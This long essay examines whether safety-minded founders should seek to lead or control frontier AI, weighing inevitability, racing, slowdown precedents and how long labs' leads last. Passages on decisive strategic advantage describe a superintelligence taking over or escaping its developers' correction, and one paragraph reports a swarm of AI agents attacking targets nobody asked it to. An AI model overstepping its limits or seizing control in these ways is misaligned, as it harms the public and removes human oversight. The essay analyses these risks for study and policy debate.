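# Should an AI lab seek control of the technology it expects to transform the world?

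## The question, the kinds of control, and the argument in six steps

People who thought artificial intelligence (AI) might be dangerous founded several of the companies that build the most capable systems. They expected the technology to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, did not trust it to go well by default, and concluded that they should help build it, if possible at the front. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds this view openly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls it a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world does better with safety-focused labs at the frontier than with developers who care less about safety. Any founder with a high opinion of their own judgement can reason the same way, so the argument deserves careful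 examination.

A founder with these beliefs has roughly four options. The least conspicuous is to join a lab that already leads and improve it from within. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says that AI safety now offers plenty of concrete projects with clear goals, where it once meant mostly theorising or trying to get anyone to care. A more ambitious founder starts a lab and tries to get ahead of the others. In a 2015 message to Elon Musk, reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. A third option is to work from outside, by testing other companies' models, as the evaluation organisation METR does, or by pressing for laws. Finally, the founder can abstain, even after starting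 a company. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges an existing company to close and to announce that it does not know how to make its product safe.

### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and people in the field often argue about AGI without defining it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes systems that might equal or surpass human performance at most intellectual tasks, possibly within a decade, and compares their likely impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions. Anthropic concedes that almost everyone who has made such a claim about their own work has been wrong. A technology with an impact on that scale is transformative, whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI.

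A frontier lab is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI are the main examples. The frontier moves, so a lab that stops building more capable models soon falls behind. Racing means speeding up development, and accepting less safety, to stay ahead of rivals. A lab need not be reckless to race. Two labs may both hurry because each expects the other to, even if both would prefer to go slowly.

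### Influence, control of the technology, control of the lab

Influence is the ability to change what other people decide, while control is the ability to decide an outcome even when they object. Discussions of AI labs often conflate the two, and also conflate controlling a technology with controlling a company.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a clear example of influence over the technology in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, though they remain free to ignore it. Outsiders can have influence too. A few weeks earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators the same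 access as employees, so that they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Such an evaluator can embarrass a company or inform a regulator, but the company still makes the decision.

A lab controls the technology when its own people decide how the world may use it. Altman proposed this kind of control to Musk in 2015. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five named people would decide the unclear cases.

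Founder control means that one founder, or a small founding group, holds enough votes and board seats inside the company to overrule everyone else. In 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of a proposed for-profit OpenAI, and that this would later shrink to 25% influence on a board of sixteen. The later arrangement would not be founder control, because a quarter of a board can persuade the other members but not overrule them.

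A founder can control a lab without the lab controlling the technology, and the reverse is also possible. A founder may rule a company so far behind that its decisions hardly matter to anyone else, while a lab with a commanding lead may answer to a board that can dismiss its founder. The most worrying case is a founder who controls a lab that controls the technology. Two of Musk's co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in 2017 that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

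Power-seeking means acting in ways that increase one's own influence or control, whatever the motive. The term is not an accusation. A founder who raises money and recruits for wholly unselfish reasons is seeking power in this sense, and to an outsider, their actions look much the same as those of a founder who simply wants to win. Legitimacy is the right to hold power in the eyes of the people subject to it, usually through consent, law or accountability. A lab can gain a great deal of power without gaining any legitimacy.

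### The six steps

In its strongest form, the case for seeking the lead runs as follows, where "we" are the founder and the lab.

1. Someone will build the technology anyway.
2. Whoever leads can shape the outcome.
3. We would shape it better than the likely alternative would.
4. Our entry does not add more danger than it removes.
5. We will keep both our control and our aims.
6. No less risky route gives comparable influence.

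Founders rarely state all six steps. The first three fit into one sentence, and Askell and colleagues come close to that in the "calculated bet". A sympathetic reader is most likely to have trouble with the last three.

The claim that someone will build the technology anyway can mean that nobody could stop it, or only that the founder's own refusal would not stop it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the stronger claim because regulation changes what markets reward: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." A founder can accept this and still make the weaker claim, which is all the argument needs. The weaker claim is easy to believe for a newcomer with no staff and no money. It gets harder to believe as the lab grows, and may no longer be true ten years after the founder enters the field. *A frontier AI company should shut down* raises this doubt about a company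 worth hundreds of billions of dollars, whose closure on grounds of danger might well change what others do.

The claim that the leader can shape the outcome also has a stronger and a weaker version. Donald Trump stated the stronger one as "whoever wins AI wins", a line Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In the weaker version, a leader gets others to follow its example through hiring, customers and published safety methods. Amodei relies on this version and calls it a "Race to the Top", by which he explicitly does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This is influence, and a founder needs a further argument to infer control from it.

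"Better than the likely alternative" means better than what would have happened if the lab had not acted. The founder only has to be preferable to whoever would otherwise lead, not wise or saintly. The alternative has varied with the speaker and the date. For Altman in 2015 it was Google. For Askell and colleagues it is developers less focused on safety, and in his 2026 essays Amodei gives heavy weight to authoritarian states. A lab may be clearly better than one of these and only doubtfully better than another, so a founder should give some account of who the rival is and how likely that rival is to lead.

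Anthropic has acknowledged for years that its entry might add danger. In 2023 the company wrote that it had to avoid safety-motivated research that speeds the deployment of dangerous technologies, but also avoid being so cautious that safety researchers only study systems far behind the frontier. Amodei now says that leading gives a company more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the company should leave the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, which is the right standard for this step. People dispute whether Anthropic meets it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing toward both better safety practice and superintelligence, and so draws rivals into both races. thezvi considers that a poor trade if the best safety practice on offer is still far from adequate.

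That a lab will keep control and that it will keep its aims are separate predictions. A lab can lose control to investors, a government or a single founder. It can also keep control while its aims drift, without any one decision that people would recognise as the turning point. Amodei points to the revenue and commercial lead that Anthropic has given up for its mission. Karpf points to the company's preparations for a stock-market listing and its lead in the race, which give it strong reasons to see its own conduct favourably. Both observations can be true. The lab has to keep its aims for as long as its choices matter, and a good record so far covers only part of that period.

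Anthropic's fullest case that no safer route would do is about research. In *Core views on AI safety* the company argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, that researchers need to see how these methods change as models grow, and that any convincing evidence of danger will also have to come from large models. Askell and colleagues add that commercial success gives a lab influence over policy and industry norms. The research argument is a good reason to have access to frontier models but a weaker reason to own them, since the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would have access without ownership. The argument for being at the frontier is weaker still as an argument for being first, since Amodei himself says that the Race to the Top works to some extent from behind, a concession that thezvi seizes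 on. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, complain more generally that people in AI feel pushed to choose between concentrating power in a few labs and letting powerful open models, which anyone can download, spread without adequate oversight. They think that safety and decentralised innovation can go together.

Even if all six steps hold, the conclusion depends on what "lead" means. Axios (2026), in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, summarised the company's bet as the view that it is better for safety-focused companies to lead than to step aside. Anthropic itself wrote of having them "at the frontier", which is a weaker claim. The case for being first needs more support than the case for being at the frontier, and the case for being in control needs more still.

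### A break-even test

A little arithmetic makes the steps easier to weigh against one another. The numbers below are an illustration and come from no data. Let *p* be the rise in the founder's chance of leading that entry brings, *b* the improvement in the outcome if the founder leads instead of the rival, and *r* the risk that entry adds for everyone, for instance by speeding up a race. Entry pays if

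*p* × *b* > *r*.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30% if the rival leads and 20% if the founder does, and that entry raises the founder's chance of leading from zero to 20%. The overall chance of catastrophe then falls from 30% to 28% (a fifth of 20 plus four-fifths of 30). If entry also adds more than 2 percentage points of risk, it does harm on balance, even though the founder is more careful than the rival.

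With an added risk of 1.5 points, entry pays by half a point. The table shows what happens when each number is halved.

| Case | Rise in chance of leading | Improvement if we lead | Expected gain | Added risk | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20 points | 10 points | 2 points | 1.5 points | +0.5 |
| Rise halved | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Improvement halved | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
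| Added risk halved | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | +1.25 |
| All three halved | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The least obvious result is in the last row, where halving every number turns a case for entry into a case against it. This happens because the gain is the product of two uncertain numbers, while the added risk is a single number. A founder who overestimates both the chance of leading and the improvement by a factor of two overestimates the gain by a factor of four. The added risk also applies no matter who ends up ahead, while the improvement comes only if the founder wins, which happens in one case in five.

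The remaining steps can be added to the same calculation. If there is only an even chance that the lab keeps its control and its aims, and a lab that loses them does no better than the rival, the expected gain drops from 2 points to 1. If working from outside would lower the risk by 1 point and add none, entering needs a net gain of more than 1 point rather than more than zero, and the starting figures no longer justify it. If abstaining also carries a 5% chance that nobody builds the technology, that chance alone would be worth 1.5 points (5% of 30), which puts abstaining ahead of entering.

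A lab can apply the test again long after it has entered. Suppose a lab already has a 60% chance of leading and could raise it to 62% by cutting short a round of safety testing. With the same 10-point improvement, the gain is 0.2 points. Most decisions to hurry are probably small and repeated, like this one, and very little added risk would make them bad.

### Which steps are factual and which are moral

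Four of the six steps are mainly factual. They concern whether others will build the technology, whether leaders shape outcomes, whether a lab will keep its control and aims, and whether another route would give comparable influence. These are questions about how companies, governments and markets behave, and evidence would settle them, though the evidence available may be poor. Amodei's statement that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" combines a factual claim with a moral one, and a reader can accept either without the other.

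The claim to shape the technology better is partly moral, because people disagree about what a good outcome is. Some may prefer a founder who would prevent accidents but concentrate wealth and power, while others may prefer the rival. In the claim about added danger, the size of the danger is a factual question. How much danger a private company may impose on people who never agreed to it is a moral question, and so is how to weigh that danger against the diseases AI might help to cure, a benefit the break-even test leaves out.

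The six steps also assume that it is morally acceptable for a group to seize the lead in a dangerous technology if it expects the result to be better. Karpf's main objection is to this assumption. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". A lab could pass the break-even test comfortably and still have no good answer to why it should be the one to decide.

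## Will the technology be built anyway?

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, so he wanted someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world, and thought it could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

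On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. Seven to ten people would start work on the first general AI. Altman, Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would decide the unclear cases. Altman also had in mind a public letter about regulating AI, but he wanted to wait until the project was going before releasing it. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

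Altman gave no reasons in these emails for thinking that nobody could stop AI, and his plan does not follow even if he was right. If someone is bound to build general AI eventually, it might still arrive in 2030 or in 2080, from Google, a government or a group of universities, after years of testing or after none. These differences are most of what matters to a person who worries about AI. For the plan to follow, Altman also had to assume that Google would probably be first, that it mattered who was first, and that his own group could overtake Google without bringing the date much closer.

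### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call a technology inevitable may be making any of these claims:

- Someone will build it at some date.
- Someone will build it at about the present pace, whatever anyone does.
- Our own choice to build or abstain makes no difference to whether and when it arrives.

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of the claim that the technology will be built at some point. He suggests that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort more or less ceases. The conjecture gives no date, so it is compatible with a delay of a century. Altman's "almost definitely not" supports only the claim that the technology will be built at some point.

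The claim about pace is much stronger. It implies that laws, funding decisions and public opinion could not change the date by much. Anyone who dismisses regulation as futile needs something like it, but a founder's case for entering the field needs only the claim about their own choice.

A founder whose choice made no difference would have no reason to enter. So a founder who argues that the technology will be built anyway has to believe that entering would change who leads, and perhaps how carefully they work, while hardly changing when the technology arrives. In 2015 those beliefs were hard to reconcile. Ilya Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing, and that top people produce such ideas. If so, a new lab with many of the top fifty researchers and a great deal of money could well bring the date forward. Altman could have replied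 that the same researchers would otherwise have worked for Google, whose DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits. That would reduce the effect of entry but not eliminate it.

### Grace's case that people can slow a technology down

Grace (2022) disputed the claim about pace in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that people who feared extinction from AI had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence while dismissing a slowdown as hopelessly ambitious, and she saw no good reason to hold the two projects to such different standards. Her definition of slowing down includes reducing progress in general, moving effort from risky work to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

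Grace's main evidence is that people leave many valuable technologies alone or take them up far more slowly than they could. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food, human cloning and the genetic alteration of human embryos. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even where nobody objects, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

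She also thinks coordination can be much easier than agreeing on a world treaty. No treaty is needed to stop people from eating sand, for example, because hardly anyone wants to. If AI is so dangerous that building it would be bad for the builder, accurate information might do much to deter people from building it. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

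Many countries avoid human cloning and embryo editing without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. These look like Grace's best examples, but the evidence is thin. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, includes human genetic engineering among the plausible cases that the group has not investigated. Nuclear power and geoengineering are better tests because the group has investigated them.

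### What held back nuclear power and geoengineering

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew on case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear power capacity cut the cost of new plants by a fairly constant fraction. Public opposition and stricter rules then raised construction costs, and according to Korzekwa, safety oversight in the United States eventually multiplied them by ten. With fewer plants being built, the industry also learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. Accidents such as Fukushima gave opponents a memorable argument. Regulators also had reason to be cautious, since they take the blame when an approved plant fails and get little credit when one works well.

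AI Impacts estimates that the countries that held back on nuclear power gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives each year. That is strong evidence against the claim about pace, but no evidence against the claim that the technology will be built eventually, because Italy's ban on nuclear power did not stop France from building plenty of it.

Geoengineering is closer to a technology that nobody has used. One proposal would spray aerosols into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion, so a single large country could afford it. Climate scientists and activists blocked even small experiments, then cited the lack of evidence that the method was safe. The subject was close to taboo among scientists until 2006, when the influential climate scientist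 Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A taboo among a few hundred specialists can evidently hold back a valuable technology for decades, and one respected person can do a lot to end it. This gives founders reason to doubt that a single entrant changes nothing.

These cases resemble AI too little to support Grace's argument. Korzekwa notes that AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it, so it is probably too late for a taboo. Inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. He also doubts that restricting the use of AI would slow its development as much as restricting reactors slowed nuclear power, since a lab might make a lot of progress with little deployment. The danger from nuclear power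 grows roughly with the number of plants, while a single AI system might endanger everyone, so a slowdown as effective as the nuclear one could still fail. Korzekwa expects social norms to carry over best from nuclear power to AI. He thinks the world would be much safer if people came to regard building AI in defiance of the rules as they regard building an unlicensed reactor.

### Money, rivals and the cost of waiting

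The most obvious reply to Grace is that AI is commercially valuable. The benefits of nuclear power and a cooler planet spread across whole societies, so no company could collect most of them. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show real resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers. In 2023 Korzekwa estimated the whole field's annual funding at about $100 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

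Grace answers that even a very large incentive is finite, and that a machine that destroys its owner has no commercial value. This is correct, but it helps only if the owner sees the danger in time. A lab earns money from each model it builds along the way, and the dangerous one may look like the next profitable product.

Another reply is that there are too many capable builders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, expects five others to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. Dario Amodei's figures suggest a smaller gap. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, one lab stopping would seem to delay the technology by only a few months.

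Those gaps may understate the effect of stopping, because they measure how fast rivals follow a leader whose products they can study. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so regulation can prevent innovation more easily than it can stop a technology from spreading. It adds that countries that flout international rules do not usually attract innovators. If rivals depend heavily on the leader, they will also slow down when the leader stops. This argument strengthens the case for restraint by an established lab, but adds little to the case for restraint by a newcomer, which has nothing yet for others to copy.

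Grace also thinks a delay of a year or two is worth having. In that time safety research continues, governments change, public opinion can shift quickly, and each year gives humanity eight billion more person-years to improve matters. She doubts that a slowdown would have to be so short, since regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer.

The most serious moral objection to delay is that people will die while they wait. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive would kill about 133 times as many.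 On average, the delay would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. These figures are illustrative, count only people alive today, and assume that researchers use the year well. Grace adds that narrower AI systems could supply some of the medical benefits in the meantime.

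The number of deaths that delay would cause, however large, can't support the claim that the technology is inevitable, because delay can cause deaths only if it is possible. A founder can't consistently say both that the technology will arrive on the same date regardless and that patients will die if the founder holds back.

### How the belief can come true

A lab that builds the technology because it believes others will build it anyway gives those others a reason to believe the same. In 2015 Altman cited Google, and any later founder could cite Google and OpenAI. Once enough labs have reasoned this way, the belief is true, even if it was false at the start.

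Grace describes a simple game that shows how this can happen. (A later section covers fuller models of racing.) Two players each decide whether to build, and a player who builds loses one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The table gives one player's expected result in each case.

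| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| We build | −6 | −1 |
| We abstain | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best to copy the other, so neither has a reason to change course once both abstain or both build, although both expect to lose six units if both build. With these numbers, a player should build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above 20%. Two labs that each think the other will probably abstain, but allow a one-in-four chance that it won't, will both build, and each will then feel that it was right to be suspicious. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In this game, following that advice can be enough to bring about the outcome both players wanted to avoid, though it is sensible in most businesses.

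The game has this structure only when both players take the danger seriously. With the same payoffs, a player who puts the chance of disaster below 45% does better by building even if the rival abstains. Grace says she made up the numbers, and that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of research. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 units instead of ten, the threshold falls from 45% to just under 1%. A lab that sees almost no danger, or cares little about it, will build regardless of what it expects others to do. Its rivals are then right to call the technology inevitable, for reasons that don't depend on their belief.

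Better information about rivals would weaken the trap. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman complained that they were making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards. They decided to publish OpenAI's progress on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, to give labs a shared measure of their models' capabilities. For much the same reason, Amodei considers his proposed embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement on pace.

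### What the labs' leaders say in 2026

By late 2026 neither Altman nor Amodei treated the pace of AI development as fixed. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how later ones might go wrong. He now believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. AI's growing role in building its successors persuaded him, as did an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Korzekwa had noted how strongly accidents shaped attitudes to nuclear power. Amodei still says nobody can stop AI development altogether, but he no longer claims that its pace is fixed.

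Altman has moved further from his 2015 email. In September 2026 he said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. In November he and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. The reasoning in the 2015 email implies that such a refusal would only let someone worse build it. They asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment, which makes sense only if the other labs' decisions are still open. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the commitment restrains OpenAI only when building superintelligence would surrender that control, and OpenAI may not recognise when that is the case.

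The labs' actions give weaker evidence than their leaders' words. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. One lab can change its own schedule, but it is too early to say whether the frontier as a whole has slowed. Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he thinks a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and that he wants the law to bind every frontier lab.

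Grace's guess about ten leaders has therefore been only partly tested. Two of the most important leaders now agree with her that the pace can change, but both say they need their rivals to change with them. A founder who now starts another frontier lab, on the grounds that someone will build the technology anyway, adds one more party whose agreement the others will need.

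## Does the leading lab get to decide how things turn out?

A founder whose lab takes the lead still has to use that lead to bring about a better outcome. In May 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a federal court in Oakland, California, that the first company to develop AGI would gain "a very big advantage", and that its lead over the others would keep growing. Musk's lawyers had called Russell as an expert witness in Musk's case against OpenAI and paid him $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The fee is a reason for some caution, but Russell's testimony did little to recommend seeking the lead, since he also said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI's future was itself threatening humanity.

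A founder who wants control needs Russell to be right that the lead grows, because a shrinking lead gives only temporary influence. Russell also assumed in his testimony that there would be a recognisable moment when one company comes first. Musk told the same court that AGI means AI "as smart as any human", and that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others, so two labs could meet Musk's definition a few weeks apart, or never agree on which of them had met it.

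### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. Whether a technology confers it depends on what everyone else has. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may take much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may also need to be safe from attack, now and in the future. For example, a lab whose AI could wreck the world's electricity grids would not dominate rivals who could wreck its data centres in return.

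Someone with a decisive advantage could use it to form a singleton, which *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2017) defines as a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. A dictatorship or an elected world government could be a singleton. In Bostrom's account, the agent that gains the advantage may be the superintelligence itself, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. So even if a lab wins the race, its AI could hold the advantage instead of the lab.

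A leader also might not use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article that draws on Bostrom's book, attributes this to "quintessentially human considerations" and suggests that an equally dominant AI system might face few such barriers. But the United States probably never had the option. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived an invasion that cost it a large part of its territory.

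*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes several questions about any supposed route to domination: who could take it, what materials it needs, how long the holder would have to control the AI, and how others could counter it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, while cyberweapons need only a computer. A private lab has clever staff and good software, but it depends on other companies' chip factories and on a state that can send police to its offices. It could attempt a cyberattack with what it already owns. Most other routes would need factories or laboratories, which take time to build and which other people would notice.

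### How a lead of months could become decisive

The usual explanation of how a lab could get so far ahead is that AI speeds up AI research. A lab trains a model that helps its staff write code, run experiments and find better training methods. They finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them even more.

This feedback does not necessarily make progress accelerate. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, and that each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 9, the one after that just under 7, and even an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. Some physical limit would end the process first, but by then the leader might have changed beyond recognition. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27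 months, and progress slows down. So AI that helps AI researchers will make progress accelerate only if the help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Research also includes steps that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish on a limited number of chips. If AI does a share *f* of the work twenty times faster and the rest goes at the old speed, research overall speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/20). The table applies this formula to a lab with a three-month lead that has worked at the higher speed throughout those months. The numbers are illustrative.

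| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speed | Ordinary work contained in a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 3 months |
| 50% | 1.9× | 6 months |
| 90% | 6.9× | 21 months |
| 99% | 16.8× | 50 months |
| 100% | 20× | 60 months |

The leader gains little if half the work still runs at the old speed, but if all of it is automated, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress in three months. Much of the disagreement about runaway AI is over which row of this table will apply, and how soon.

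The leader can gain a decisive advantage even if its lead doesn't grow in calendar time. A rival that follows the same path three months later gets the same speed-up three months later, and stays three months behind. But a gap that once left the rival with a slightly worse chatbot could now leave it a generation behind in weapons. To lengthen the gap, the leader has to do something the follower can't, such as buying up scarce chips or keeping its best model private so that nobody can learn from it. Followers who can copy or steal the leader's work will shorten the gap. A 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, which *Decisive strategic advantage* gives as further reading, argues that even a soft takeoff, in which AI improves gradually, can lead to a decisive advantage.

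### Who won electricity?

Most technologies have not let their leaders decide how things turned out. Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that Thomas Edison perhaps won the "race" for electricity, but he only got rich. His descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford made fortunes from cars and their companies still matter, but so do Toyota and Tesla. So many people contributed to the computer that it is hard to name a winner, and the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan.

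Alexander thinks a race has a real winner only when the technology is binary, meaning a country either has it or does not. Nuclear weapons were binary, because nobody had a slightly worse atomic bomb that destroyed half a city. He expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber. America's rivals had planes that were somewhat easier to detect, and a lab two years behind would likewise have a worse version of AI.

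Alexander makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which an AI passes some threshold and then improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind suddenly faces a rival with fusion power and starships. He doubts that this will happen while computing power so often limits progress. He also thinks it would do the winner little good. The AI would jump far beyond each level before its developers could correct it there, so he does not expect it to keep doing what they want. Losing the race is tolerable if AI is an ordinary technology, because the loser can steal it and catch up, but if it is not, people who want to race should worry much more about whether they can control what they are building.

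This is a good reply to anyone who calls AI an ordinary technology and also says that the country must win no matter what. It is less effective against a founder who already worries about AI. A careful founder will be thinking of cases between ordinary technology and an overnight explosion, in which progress speeds up over a year or two, fast enough to make a lead valuable but slow enough to allow some testing. Alexander himself accepts part of the founder's case. If someone worked out how to make AI safe, he would want them to get there before the others, though he would rather everyone adopted their method.

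His historical examples are also a little selective. He leaves out the industrial revolution, the usual comparison for transformative AI. Britain industrialised first and went on to rule roughly a quarter of the world's people. But its lead lasted for decades, and it already had a powerful navy and an empire when that lead began. The example shows that a general technology can shift the balance of power, but it gives a lab that is only weeks ahead little reason to expect the same result.

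Alexander goes further and doubts that it would matter much who won, even if a fast takeoff went well. He thinks there would be so much wealth that any leader who was not a sadist could let people enjoy it, and he believes Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet that minimal standard. If he is right, the founder's superior judgement would make very little difference. But his view requires a lot of trust in anyone with unlimited power, and a founder who disagrees with him has an extra reason to want the lead.

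### How long leads have lasted

Musk testified that in 2015 Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" in AI, ABC News reports. But OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed in front for longer than any model since.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index. Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, overtook GPT-4 on this index in February 2024. It was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These are the longest stays:

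| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, which makes the companies' positions sound less secure than they were, because OpenAI often overtook itself. It held the top for 194 consecutive days by replacing o1-mini with o1. From June 2025 it led with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and on Epoch AI's scores no other company passed it until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. A company's lead has sometimes lasted five or six months, even when each model's lead was much shorter.

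Many of the gaps are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but the uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide, so the two companies were effectively level.

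The lead over China has been longer. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, about what Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 152.7 in June. Unless the pattern changes, a lab that keeps a dangerous ability to itself can therefore expect the public to have something similar within a year.

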